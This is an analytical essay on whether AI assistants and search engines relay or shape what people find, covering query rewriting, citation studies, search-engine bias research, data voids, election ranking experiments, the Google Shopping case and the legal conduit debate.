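# AI Assistants as Search Intermediaries: Neutral Conduits or Active Shapers of What People Find

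## How search engines and AI assistants stand between people and sources

AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, answer questions in conversation. They run on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous quantities of text to continue a piece of writing word by word. They answer some questions from that training alone and search the web first for others. Google's search page also uses web search and a language model to produce AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that now appear above many results. The term "AI search" covers both assistants and search pages that retrieve web pages and write one answer from them.

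Search engines and AI assistants are information intermediaries, services that stand between people and the sources they want to reach. An intermediary is a gatekeeper when its choices decide which sources and claims reach many people. How much an assistant shapes what people find, rather than relaying what others have published, depends a good deal on how it works.

A Pew Research Center poll found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reports that 60% read AI Overviews, so more Americans encounter AI search on an ordinary results page than in a chatbot. Users cannot turn these summaries off, according to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, but after each search they can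 choose a "Web" filter that shows only links. Fewer people get news from chatbots. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey across 48 countries in which 10% of people used AI chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier.

Estimates of how much chatbot use is information-seeking vary with the definition. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, reported that one in five consumer messages to ChatGPT was a request for information. Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *WILDSEEK*, found a share of about 40% in four collections of real conversations from 2023 to 2025, but they also counted advice and some problem-solving, and their data came largely from volunteers and a model-testing website. Only about 2.3% of the information-seeking questions were about politics.

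Suppose a voter asks a question of that rare kind three weeks before polling day: "Who is standing in my local election, and what do they propose?" The voter's ward has six candidates, two of them independents.

### What a search engine does

Google divides search into three stages, crawling, indexing and serving, and warns that not all pages make it through each one. In the first, programs called crawlers follow links from known pages to new ones and download what they find. They skip pages that a site's owner has blocked, usually through a file named robots.txt, and they cannot reach pages behind a login. They would therefore miss the posts of an independent candidate who campaigns only in a members' group on a social network. That results from choices the candidate and the network made, probably without thinking about search.

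The search engine then indexes each page, which means analysing it and storing the result in a database. Google's database holds hundreds of billions of pages and other items. Low-quality pages may never be added. Google also groups pages with similar content and picks one to represent the group, so if a party gives all its candidates the same template page, one candidate's page could represent them all.

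When the voter types a query, the engine finds matching pages in its index and ranks them by hundreds of factors, including the user's location, language and device. Google's original ranking method, PageRank, treats a link from one site to another like a citation in a scientific paper. *The Future of Search* (MacKenzie, 2025) explains that a page scores well if many sites link to it, and better if those sites score well themselves. This definition is circular, but the scores can be calculated mathematically. Clicks also provide evidence, because a user who opens a page and comes straight back to the results has probably not found what they wanted. Google takes no payment for rank, but a local newspaper will still tend to beat an independent candidate's month-old homepage on both links and clicks.

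The voter sees a list of titles, addresses and short extracts, with some advertising, then opens two or three of the pages. The search engine has left out a great deal by then, but the voter makes the final selection and reads what the council, the newspaper or the candidates wrote in their own words.

### What AI search does

AI search puts a language model between the results and the reader. To answer the voter's question, it might retrieve 30 pages, read 8 of them, cite 4 and write 150 words. These numbers are illustrative, but real ones are similar.

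Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded the data that ChatGPT's website sends to the browser while it answers, running the same questions up to 28 times. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent 651 questions about US home internet to a small OpenAI model through the company's interface for software developers. Their averages per answer were these:

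| Model | Search queries | Pages retrieved | Pages cited | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 2.36 | 39 | 5.9 | Jiang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.06 | 19 | 5.6 | Jiang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 11.82 | 74 | 7.8 | Jiang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1.45 | 23 | 6.5 | Jiang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 nano | about 4 | 26 | 3 | Chen and Koudas |

The rows are not strictly comparable, since only GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 Instant were tested on the same full set of questions. Jiang and colleagues' citation counts also include supporting pages attached to a cited source, though the user may never see those pages listed. The table has no column for pages read because outsiders cannot observe how much of the retrieved text a model used.

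All of this depends on whether the assistant searches at all. According to Google's developer documentation, Gemini analyses each prompt to determine whether a search can improve the answer. ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and the user can also force a search from a menu, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* explains that administrators can disable search for workplace and university accounts. So the developer sets the default through training, and the user or the employer can override it. In the three months of answers that Chen and Koudas collected, 31% of ChatGPT's cited nothing even though web search was on, and their later replay of the questions suggests that the model had mostly not searched in those cases. If the assistant doesn't search when the voter asks,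 the answer leaves out everything published since the model's training ended, very likely including the list of candidates.

If the model does search, it rewrites the question first. The voter asked about "my local election" without naming a place, but OpenAI says ChatGPT can estimate a user's area from their IP address. If that estimate is wrong by even one town, the voter may get a confident answer about the wrong ward. OpenAI says ChatGPT may also use saved memories of earlier conversations, so a user who once mentioned being vegan and now asks for nearby restaurants may get a search for vegan ones.

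Rewriting a query also adds content. Google's version, which it calls "query fan-out", runs several related searches at once. In Google's example, a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the searches might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals", each of which presumes something the user did not mention. For the voter, the model might run one search for the list of candidates, one for the manifestos of the two largest parties and one for local housing plans, though the voter did not ask about housing in particular. These searches put independents, and voters whose main issue is buses, at a disadvantage before any pages come back.

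Measurements suggest that these rewrites do much more than clean up the user's wording. In the runs of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 Instant whose searches Jiang and colleagues could see, the model never sent the user's question as typed. When the question was in Chinese, about two thirds of the runs searched only in English. Chen and Koudas first asked ChatGPT's model, without search, which brands it would recommend for each question. It later wrote a brand into its searches in 67% of cases if it had recommended that brand, and in 11% if it had not. They did not test politicians, but if the same pattern holds for politics, it favours parties that were prominent in the training text.

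The rewritten queries then go to a search supplier. Some developers own their supplier. Microsoft's Copilot assistant sends a short query to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and Google's AI features draw on Google's index. OpenAI sometimes sends queries to outside suppliers, which may include Bing for workplace accounts. Publishers also influence which pages the assistant can use. To be eligible for ChatGPT's results, a site must allow OpenAI's crawler. To be eligible for Google's AI features, a page must be in Google's index and qualify for an ordinary search extract, and its site must be included in the AI features in Search Console, Google's control panel for site owners. If the local newspaper has opted out, the only report of the candidates' debate may be absent from the 30 pages, and readers will not be able to tell from the answer that it is missing.

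The supplier's ranking settles the rest of the 30, and the user cannot reproduce it by searching for themselves. Of the pages that ChatGPT retrieved in the replay by Chen and Koudas, 97% did not appear in Google's top 50 for the same searches, although about half came from websites that did. Nor is the set stable. When Jiang and colleagues put the same question to GPT-5.5 Instant 20 times, about 45% of all the pages it retrieved turned up in just one of the runs. Two neighbours who ask the same thing on the same evening may get answers that rest on different pages. (Whether the mix tilts towards particular outlets or viewpoints is a separate question, which researchers study through audits.)

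The order in which pages arrive strongly affects which 8 of the 30 the assistant selects. In Chen and Koudas's replay, ChatGPT cited 44% of the pages at the top of its own ranking and 3.5% of those ranked eleventh to twentieth. Position itself explains part of this difference. In an experiment that showed the model the same eight sources in different orders, it cited a given source in 60% of answers when the source came first and in 43% when it came last; Gemini's model showed no such effect. Training also contributes, because a website that the model would have named without searching had 1.6 times the odds of being cited at equal rank. The assistant probably selects the council's official list of candidates but probably not an independent's homepage in twenty-third place. The search supplier and the developer together determine that outcome.

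Users can influence this only by choosing a slower "thinking" mode, where the product offers one. GPT-5.4 Thinking searched again at least once in 71% of runs. The later rounds were narrower, with more than half of the queries limited to a named website. Jiang and colleagues note that their data do not show that the extra searching finds better pages.

The model then writes the answer, and with 150 words for six candidates, it has about one 25-word sentence for each manifesto. These sentences are new text that none of the eight pages contains, and the developer's influence is strongest at this stage. Developers first train a model to predict text and then fine-tune it for particular tasks. They also add what *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) calls a pre-prompt, a set of instructions placed before every conversation about what kind of answer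 to give and what behaviour to avoid. Together, the training and the pre-prompt set the answer's tone and length and determine what the model refuses. They also affect whether the candidates appear in alphabetical order or by size of party, and whether a disputed promise comes with a caveat. A developer that wants to stay clear of elections can have the model only refer the voter to an official website, in which case the answer contains none of the candidates' proposals.

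Material from the model's training also appears in the text as plain fact. Chen and Koudas found that for 46% of ChatGPT's mentions of brands not named in the question, no cited page named the brand either. They used commercial questions and a small model, so the figure may not apply to politics. Still, the voter could read a remark about the sitting councillor's record that came from training, in a paragraph otherwise based on retrieved pages.

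The citations come last. In Google's system for developers, each citation links a passage of the answer, marked by its first and last characters, to a web address. Four of the eight pages get a link, and the other four may have influenced the wording without being cited. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,000 answers that much older models gave in March and April 2025. Sonar, the model of the AI search company Perplexity, visited about ten relevant pages per question and cited three or four, while Gemini gave no clickable source in 92% of its answers. On identical questions, the systems added between 0.19 and 0.45 citations for each extra page visited, which suggests that the gap between pages visited and pages cited was a design decision more than a technical limit.

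The record since then is mixed. In the answers that Chen and Koudas collected between June and September 2026, Gemini left 16% without a citation, while Sonar left 96% without one. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), a paper on brand visibility in AI search, cautions against reading citations as a complete list of what a system retrieved. All 22,315 addresses that ChatGPT cited in the replay by Chen and Koudas were pages its own search had returned, but this does not show that the pages supported the sentences citing them. OpenAI warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises users to open them and check.

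### Answers from training alone

When the model does not search, most of these steps disappear, and so do the sources. During training, a model processes huge amounts of text, predicts each next word and adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. Only these numbers remain after training, and they don't record which document each piece of information came from, so nobody can trace a given sentence in an ordinary answer to a particular page. If the voter asks for a source anyway, the model may supply one that does not exist, which Sadeddine and colleagues list among the risks of using language models for search.

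The answer about the local election is likely to be poor, because the model's training may have ended months before nominations closed. The model can describe what the national parties generally stand for, name the candidates from last time, or reply that it lacks current information, which is the most useful of the three. Questions about the independents get the worst answers because little has been written about them. Chen and Koudas observed something similar with small software companies that the models had little information about. They asked for a ranking of products twice, using the same request, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed on a scale where 1 means the same order. Agreement was 0.36 without web search and 0.59 with it.

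Retrieval gives the voter something to check and makes answers about obscure subjects steadier. But the answers still draw on what the model learned in training, and the voter can seldom tell which parts came from training and which from retrieved sources. MacKenzie observes that classical search sent users to other sites, whereas using a chatbot is "largely self-contained", with sources that resemble the further reading at the end of a textbook chapter.

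### Conduit, editor, adviser

Such a service might act as a conduit, an editor or author, or an adviser. A conduit passes on other people's content without adding to it or judging it, so the voter's 150 words would be a shorter version of the information from the council and the candidates. An editor or author produces a selection or a text that counts as its own expression, so the 150 words would be the company's account of the race. An adviser serves the user's own search and owes the user loyalty, so the test of the 150 words would be how well they helped the voter find out what he or she wanted to know.

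## What research on search-engine bias found

The conduit, editor and adviser views all began as views of search engines, in a dispute about search-engine bias, meaning a systematic tilt in how an engine indexes, ranks or displays sources. Hardly anyone denied that the tilt exists, but people disagreed about whether it does harm and whether anyone could build an engine without it.

### Who gets left out

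*Shaping the Web* (Introna and Nissenbaum, 2000) framed the debate by arguing that search engines systematically leave out some sites, and some types of site, while giving prominence to others, partly by design and partly by accident. The engines of the time relied heavily on links as evidence of relevance. Phillips-Brown (2023) explains in *Algorithmic neutrality* that pages featuring dominant voices tend to attract more links than pages featuring minority voices, so an engine that relies too much on links overrates the dominant ones. A page that few people can find also has trouble attracting new links, so it stays hard to find.

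Introna and Nissenbaum doubted that the threat of dissatisfied users leaving would discipline search engines. According to Granka (2010), in *The Politics of Search*, they did not expect the market to offer enough choice and competition, and they predicted that commercial engines would pander to mass tastes. (Users also cannot complain about a page they never knew existed.) Introna and Nissenbaum wanted public oversight of search engines and disclosure of exactly how they index and rank pages.

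Neither had arrived ten years later, when Granka, who worked at Google as well as Stanford, reviewed the argument. Granka thought that full disclosure would help spammers more than searchers, because people had already used the published principles of ranking to push pages up unfairly. Engines might also copy one another's formulas, and a site that ranked badly on one would then rank badly on all of them. The point about spam is a good one, but it only counts against publishing the formula to everyone, since an auditor could still inspect it in confidence.

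The law professor Eric Goldman agreed that search engines are biased but saw no cause for alarm. In *Search Engine Bias and the Demise of Search Engine Utopianism* (2006), he described them as media companies whose automation makes them look more objective than they are. People decide which pages to index, which factors count in the ranking and how much weight each one gets, and they sometimes intervene manually. In November 2005, for example, Google used an advertising slot on its results page for "Jew" to tell users that it, too, found the results disturbing. These choices favour some content over the rest, and Goldman called the resulting bias "necessary and desirable" because companies make the choices to satisfy their audiences. In *Search Engine Bias Article*, a blog post announcing the essay, he accused advocates of regulation of trying to write their own idea of good results into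 law.

Later evidence supports Goldman's view that search engines exercise editorial judgement. *Control Search Rankings, Control the World* (Coghlan, Chia and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies tune their rankings to the assessments of human raters, and that Google's instructions to its raters run to 168 pages. Goldman's forecast that personalised results would soon ease many of the worries about bias has held up less well. Personalisation can change which site comes first for a given user, but the top site still gets most of the attention.

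The defence also assumes that a search company's interests match those of its users. Google's founders, Brin and Page, doubted this as graduate students. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), they expected engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". On their prototype, the top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phone calls distract drivers, which an engine that sold phone advertising would have struggled to justify to its advertisers. They had also noticed that a major search engine did not return a large airline's homepage for searches of the airline's name, a query for which the airline had bought an expensive advertisement.

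Brin and Page thought users would rebel if a search engine openly sold top places but would tolerate subtler bias. An engine could add a small factor to the scores of "friendly" companies and subtract one from those of competitors, and outsiders would find this very hard to detect. They proposed a competitive, transparent search engine run by academics. They founded Google as a company the same year, and advertising became its main source of income. The appendix contains anecdotes and a prediction about incentives but no measurements. Regulators did not produce a documented case until almost two decades later.

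Some of the worst results had no commercial motive that anyone has identified. Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) showed that searches for "Black girls" returned pornography, even to people who were not looking for it. When Phillips-Brown checked again in mid-2024, the major engines no longer returned sexualised results for that query, but they still did for "Argentinian girls" and "Thai girls". This suggests that the companies had fixed the results for the query that made the news and left much of the underlying problem unfixed.

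### What a rank is worth

A low rank does harm because people concentrate on the top of a results page. Eye-tracking and click studies reviewed by Coghlan and colleagues have repeatedly found that the top result gets most of the attention and that attention drops quickly after it. Few users go beyond the results visible without scrolling, typically six or seven on a desktop computer. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) reports that fewer than 3% of Bing queries lead to a visit to the second page.

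A result at the top therefore gets clicks partly for being at the top, an effect that researchers call position bias. A simple model separates it from the quality of the result:

chance of a click = chance that the user examines that rank × chance that the result appeals to a user who examines it

Suppose users always examine the first result, examine the second half the time and examine the third a quarter of the time. If all three results are equally good, and each has a 0.4 chance of being clicked when examined, their overall chances of a click are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The first result gets four times as many clicks as the third for the same quality. Improving the third result could not get it as many clicks as the first, because even if everyone who examined it clicked on it, its chance of a click would be only 0.25.

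Clicks also affect the ranking. Granka describes how engines promote results that people click on often, and compares this to a democratic system in which users vote with their clicks. Position bias weakens the comparison, because most users look only at the top results. An engine that relied on raw clicks would rate the first result as four times as useful as the third and keep it first. Engineers can correct for this by dividing a result's click rate by the chance that users examine it (0.1 ÷ 0.25 = 0.4), provided they have a good estimate of that chance. The model also treats appeal as independent of rank, but someone who trusts the search engine may find a page more appealing because it came first.

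### Queries with little good content

Ranking works badly when there is little good content to rank. Golebiewski, who worked on Bing, and boyd, a researcher at Microsoft and the institute Data & Society, used the name "data voids" for search terms whose relevant content is scarce, missing or deeply problematic. Their harmless example is a search for Harrold-Oklaunion, a place in Texas with roughly 500 people. The first page of results was mostly automatically generated weather, property and directory listings. Anyone who wrote a few pages with the town's name and did a little search optimisation could have got them onto that first page.

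Their worst example is the search that Dylann Roof described in a manifesto before murdering nine people at a church in Charleston in 2015. Roof searched Google for "black on white crime" and found the site of the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group. Hardly anyone outside such groups wrote pages using that phrase, so the results came almost entirely from them. After the murders, news coverage added other results for the phrase, and white nationalists moved on to a new one.

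Breaking news creates another kind of data void. Few people had ever searched for Sutherland Springs, a small Texas town, until a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Within hours, manipulators on Twitter and Reddit had linked the gunman's name to "Antifa", and the claim appeared in the first page of results and the suggested searches. Newsweek then ran a headline attributing the claim to far-right media, but the results page cut the headline short, so searchers saw the accusation without the attribution.

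Some data voids arise without deliberate manipulation. An image search for "CEO" returned mostly white men, and Golebiewski and boyd traced this to the make-up of the profession, the labelling of stock photographs and earlier users' clicks. A later edition of their report, summarised by Nieman Lab (2019), lists five types of void, including terms that manipulators coin to create one and outdated terms that other writers no longer use.

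Deleting the bad pages does not help much, because new ones can fill the same gap. Golebiewski and boyd wanted people to write better pages for the vulnerable queries. Looking back in Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), boyd also identified a design problem. Designers had built the search engines of the time to return something, so users were never told when there was too little information. The evidence shows that a determined group can find and exploit a data void, but it consists of individual cases, most involving rare searches, so it cannot establish how often ordinary users encounter one.

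### Rankings and votes

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested whether search rankings can change opinions as well as clicks. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* (2015), they reported five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants read short descriptions of the candidates, stated a preference, researched the candidates on a mock search engine for up to 15 minutes, and then stated a preference again. Some saw pages favourable to one candidate ranked first, while others saw pages favourable to the opponent first or a mixed order. In four of the experiments, Americans judged the candidates in Australia's 2010 election, whom few of them knew. The fifth involved 2,150 voters in India during the 2014 general election.

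Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased rankings could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more. Many participants showed no awareness of the bias, especially when the researchers disguised it by placing a page favoring the other candidate near the top.

The percentage measures growth in the favoured candidate's support. If 50 people out of 100 preferred that candidate before searching and 60 did afterwards, the shift is 20%, although the candidate gained only 10 people in 100. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, cite the work as showing a shift among up to 20% of undecided voters, which is a different quantity.

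The set-up also made a large effect more likely. The mock engine was almost the participants' only source on the candidates, its whole ranking favoured one candidate, and the researchers measured opinions minutes later. Real voters also hear from friends, television and the campaigns, and they have weeks to change their minds again. The shift was considerably smaller in India, where participants were choosing between politicians they already knew. The experiments are good evidence that the order of results alone can change uninformed people's opinions. They did not test whether any company has tilted its rankings in this way, and they cannot be used to estimate how many votes would change if one did.

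A follow-up by Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2017), repeated the experiment and found a shift of 39%. A warning that the ranking was biased cut this to 22%, and a more detailed warning cut it to 14%. Only alternating the pages for each candidate removed the effect.

*Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search* (Robertson et al., 2023) examined ordinary use of the search engine. During the 2018 and 2020 US elections, volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the results Google showed them and the links they followed. In both years, the news sites participants chose matched their own politics more closely, and were more often unreliable, than the sites Google had shown them. Robertson and colleagues concluded that users' own choices drove their consumption of partisan news more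 than Google's ranking did.

This is strong evidence against the idea that Google was sealing its users into partisan bubbles. It doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, which tested what a deliberately tilted ranking could do. The ranking may also still have had some influence, since people chose from pages that Google had already selected, and their earlier choices may have shaped what they wanted. In *Bias, Skew and Search Engines Suffice to Explain Online Toxicity*, Farrell and Shalizi argue more generally that researchers cannot readily separate the effects of machine learning from users' existing tastes.

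### The dispute over search neutrality

In 2005 Adam and Shivaun Raff started Foundem, a British price-comparison site. In June 2006 Google changed its algorithm, and Foundem fell from the top three results to a rank in the 70s. It kept a top place on Yahoo's and Microsoft's engines. The Raffs responded by campaigning for "search neutrality", the principle that search engines should rank results on relevance alone.

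In *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2010), the law professor James Grimmelmann examined eight meanings of "search neutrality" and rejected them all. If neutrality means treating all websites equally, it defeats the purpose of a search engine. If it means maximising relevance, it is too vague for a regulator to enforce. If it means returning only objectively correct results, someone else decides what users may see. In passages quoted on Kevin Kelly's blog, The Technium, Grimmelmann also argued that Foundem's better rank elsewhere proved little, because Yahoo might just as well have been the one that was wrong. An engine with no values of its own would reproduce those of the web, which was heavily commercial and full of spam.

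In a blog post about the essay, Grimmelmann named antitrust, copyright and stealth marketing as legitimate concerns about search engines, each with a better-established body of law. He later proposed, in *Speech Engines*, treating search engines as advisers to their users. Others thought existing law did too little. Edelman (2011), in *Bias in Search Results?*, argued that regulators should intervene because so many other sites depended on so few search engines. Pasquale (2013), in *Paradoxes of Digital Antitrust*, criticised the US Federal Trade Commission for failing to explain why it ended its investigation of Google without acting on search bias.

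Phillips-Brown gives the sceptics a firmer argument but draws a less sceptical conclusion. On this account, a search engine that aims at relevance is neutral only if nothing except relevance affects its ranking. But relevance has several dimensions. Suppose someone searches for "hurricane". One page explains in detail how hurricanes form and tells the story of an obscure storm, while another covers formation briefly and discusses Hurricane Katrina. The first page has more information about hurricanes in general, and the second covers a storm that more people talk about. The concept of relevance doesn't determine how to weigh popularity against detail, so whoever designs the ranking must decide on other grounds.

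Sometimes the user's purpose settles the matter, but a child who is just curious about hurricanes has no purpose that precise. Choosing at random doesn't settle it either. Phillips-Brown imagines a newspaper that can interview one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If it draws lots among the candidates, the chance that a Republican gets the interview is four in six. If it draws lots between the parties first, each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican has a one-in-eight chance. So it can treat the candidates equally or the parties equally, but not both.

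Some complaints about bias still have merit. When relevance doesn't settle which of two pages should rank higher, a search engine has to complement it with some other value, and people can reasonably disagree about which one. But no search engine has to let another value override relevance by ranking a less relevant page above a more relevant one, as when an operator buries an exposé of a politician it supports.

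Some complaints about search engines object to the aim of ranking pages by relevance alone. In December 2016 a neo-Nazi site came first on Google for "did the Holocaust happen?". Google said that its algorithms calculated relevance and that it did not endorse the page, but later removed the page from the results. A page denying the Holocaust is relevant in the sense that it answers the question, so people who object to its rank want a search engine to aim at truth as well.

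Auditors need a baseline to judge whether search results are neutral. Before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections, Damião and colleagues had bots enter neutral queries, such as "European elections 2024", into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo. In the five EU countries they studied, the results mentioned the radical right more than any other political family. Whether that is bias depends on whether mentions should be equal for all families or follow parliamentary seats, polls or press coverage. Damião and colleagues found more mentions of the far right than past elections, polls and media coverage would predict.

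That makes the finding more reliable than a simple count would be. Still, the researchers searched only headlines and web addresses, so an article attacking a party counted the same as one praising it. Their US results also depended heavily on how one issue, the economy, was classified. Google strongly favoured issues that mattered more to Republican voters, which made up 83% of the total, but the figure fell to 62% when the researchers left out the economy.

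### Google Shopping

The European Commission was able to act against Google without defining a neutral ranking, because it only had to show that Google applied different rules to its own service than to its competitors. In June 2017 it fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service, Google Shopping, over rivals including Foundem. Google showed Google Shopping prominently at or near the top of the page, and the algorithms that demoted rival services did not apply to it. Even the best-placed rival appeared on average only on the fourth page.

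The Commission also had to show that a result's position mattered, so position bias became evidence in a legal case. It reported that the ten results on Google's first page received about 95% of clicks on ordinary results. Because that figure might only reflect good ranking, the Commission added that moving the first result to third place cut its clicks by about half, even though the page itself was the same.

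Phillips-Brown treats the case as an example of Google's financial interests overriding relevance. It resembles the favouritism that Brin and Page predicted, although they expected it to be too small to detect. The EU's General Court upheld the fine in 2021, and its Court of Justice did so in September 2024, 18 years after Foundem fell down the rankings.

### From a list to a single answer

The arguments about exclusion carry over to AI search most directly. An assistant that retrieves pages from a search index cannot use a page the index lacks, so it inherits the omissions that worried Introna and Nissenbaum. Phillips-Brown notes that the argument about neutrality also covers engines that answer a question directly. The argument is clearer for a 150-word answer about six local candidates than for a list, because the answer's writer, human or machine, must decide how many words each candidate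 gets. The warning about mixed motives also applies to any assistant whose developer earns money from the companies and products it describes.

Data voids also affect AI assistants, and a written answer can hide them. A user who searches for Harrold-Oklaunion sees a page of directory listings and can tell that there isn't much to find. When Memon and West (2024), in *Search engines post-ChatGPT*, asked about "Jevin's theory of social echoes", which they had made up, the AI search products Perplexity and Arc both explained it confidently and supplied false citations. Those were early systems, but voids still affect newer ones. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a small study of chatbots that occasionally cited Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, found little evidence that Russia had "groomed" the models by flooding the web. Gaps in credible coverage could explain the citations. Maristany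 de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, reports earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting such gaps. Both accounts can be true, since a gap explains why an assistant picks up a page but not who put it there.

With an AI assistant, position bias affects which sources the model cites instead of which links a person clicks. The click formula describes a person looking down a list, so it reveals little about how someone reads a paragraph. But the model works from a ranked list of its own, and in Chen and Koudas's experiment, ChatGPT's model cited the same source more often when it came first. If an assistant retrieves 30 pages and reads 8, the other 22 have no chance of examination. A reader of the answer may not know those pages exist, whereas a user of an ordinary search engine can scroll down to the ninth result.

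The numbers from Epstein and Robertson do not transfer to AI assistants, because their experiments varied the order of whole pages that participants then opened and read. Researchers have to measure the effect of an assistant's written answer separately. Alternating pages for each candidate, the remedy that worked best in 2017, has no direct equivalent in a single paragraph, where any balance has to come from the wording.

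Of the findings here, the reassuring result from Robertson and colleagues depends most on search results being a list. People could choose news that was more partisan overall than the results Google showed them because Google gave them several sources to choose from. Someone who reads an assistant's single answer still chooses the question and can open the citations, but the assistant has already chosen among the sources and combined what they say. Memon and West argue that a list lets users see where information comes from and check one source against another, and that a synthesised answer inevitably reduces depth and diversity.

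A case like Google Shopping would also be harder to prove against an AI developer. The Commission could show which results page a rival appeared on and count the clicks it lost. An assistant that recommends its developer's own product may mention no rival, and the sources behind its answers vary between runs, as Jiang and colleagues found. An investigator would need to ask the same questions many times and compare how often the answers favoured the developer's products with how often they favoured rivals'.

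## The view that AI assistants are conduits for other people's content

The idea that a carrier should not be held responsible for the messages it carries is older than the web. David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, traces it to the 1930s, when US courts began to relax liability for companies that passed on other people's words by telegraph or radio. A federal appeals court later protected local television stations that had broadcast CBS's *60 Minutes*, even though they had the power to edit their broadcasts. The court reasoned that every station would otherwise have needed a full-time editorial board to check what the network sent it.

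Some writers saw search engines the same way, as "passive, neutral conduits for websites' speech", in the words of Grimmelmann, who rejected the description. Google now describes AI Overviews in much the same way. In June 2026, after a Munich court held it liable for false claims in an overview, the company said that overviews are "designed to reflect the information that exists on the web", as quoted in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Google added that overviews can miss context or misread a page, but so can ordinary search results. In a second statement, reported in Canadian Lawyer's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, it said the case was about narrow errors and not about the way AI Overviews "displays web content", a verb that would also suit a list of links.

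### The case for the conduit view

The fullest version of the argument concerns Section 230, a 1996 US safe-harbour law that shields intermediaries from liability for content supplied by others. In *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*, published in Techdirt in March 2023, Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the trade group Chamber of Progress, argued that the law covers assistants as well as search engines. She wrote that ChatGPT "does not invent, create, or develop outputs absent any prompting" and that its output is "entirely composed of third-party information scraped from the web".

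On this view, the voter who asks about a local election chose the topic, and the council, the newspaper and the candidates wrote the material. Software automatically turned that material into 150 words. Nobody at the company had heard of the ward or decided what to say about its six candidates, so it is hard to attribute an error in the answer to any person there.

Google made a similar argument in a Berlin trademark dispute over AI answers that listed cheap imitations of branded perfumes. It said that it only summarised information from other people's pages and did not actively approve the text (LG Berlin II, 2026). The regional court in Berlin accepted this a few days after the Munich court had rejected a similar defence.

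How far the user's role excuses the company depends on what the user asked for. *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, gives the example of someone who tells ChatGPT to make up a harmful lie about the actor Tony Danza. That user intends the libel, and it seems unfair to blame the company if the user tricked its software into helping. But the voter asked an honest question and didn't write the searches that followed.

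Automation is also a weaker excuse than it sounds. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* objects that the provider chooses the model, sets its parameters and decides how answers are structured and displayed. The sentence about the ward therefore came from a system that people at the company chose, even though none of them chose the sentence itself. But people also choose the systems that produce ordinary search rankings, so this objection alone can't show that an assistant is less of a conduit than a search engine.

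Defenders therefore rely heavily on precedent. Search engines rearranged other people's words for years before chatbots arrived, and US courts allowed it. Miers cites a case about the short extracts that Google generates under each search result. The appeals court accepted that an extract could be a separate piece of content, but protected Google because all the material came from the linked page. Another court protected autocomplete, which suggests the rest of a query as the user types. It reasoned that a suggestion pairing a man's name with "criminal" showed only that other websites and users had made that connection.

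These precedents are better than critics tend to admit, because an extract can do real damage. Google changed the meaning of Newsweek's headline about the Sutherland Springs gunman just by cutting it short. But anyone who clicked could read the full headline, and anyone it harmed could complain to Newsweek. Autocomplete also differs from an answer, because it suggests a question and doesn't state that anything is true.

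### From a quotation to an answer with no source

Whether the precedents apply to an AI answer depends on the particular answer. Suppose one of the independents has written on a homepage, "I will vote against closing Mill Lane library unless the council finds a cheaper site nearby." An assistant could use that sentence in several ways, or not use it at all.

| Type of output | What the voter reads | What the voter can check it against |
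|---|---|---|
| Verbatim quotation | "I will vote against closing Mill Lane library unless the council finds a cheaper site nearby." | The homepage |
| Summary of one page | The candidate wants to keep a library in the area. | The homepage |
| Synthesis of eight pages | Four of the six candidates oppose closing the library, but none has said how to pay for it. | Eight pages, read together |
| Answer with no source | The candidate has campaigned on the library for years. | Nothing |

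The conduit description fits the quotation almost perfectly, because the candidate wrote every word and the assistant only picked the sentence. The assistant could still mislead readers by ending the quotation at "library", which would make a conditional promise look unconditional.

The conduit view fits the summary fairly well. The wording is new, but the candidate made the same claim, and a voter who doubts the summary can find any mistake by comparing it with a single page. The summary is close to the extract under a search result, so the precedent of those extracts seems a reasonable guide.

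The description starts to fail when the assistant synthesizes its sources, even if every word it writes is accurate. Nobody published the claim that four of the six candidates oppose the closure; the model reached that number by counting a conditional promise as opposition. And "none has said how to pay for it" is a claim about what the pages leave out, so it depends on which pages the assistant retrieved. A candidate may have costed the plan in full on a page it didn't retrieve.

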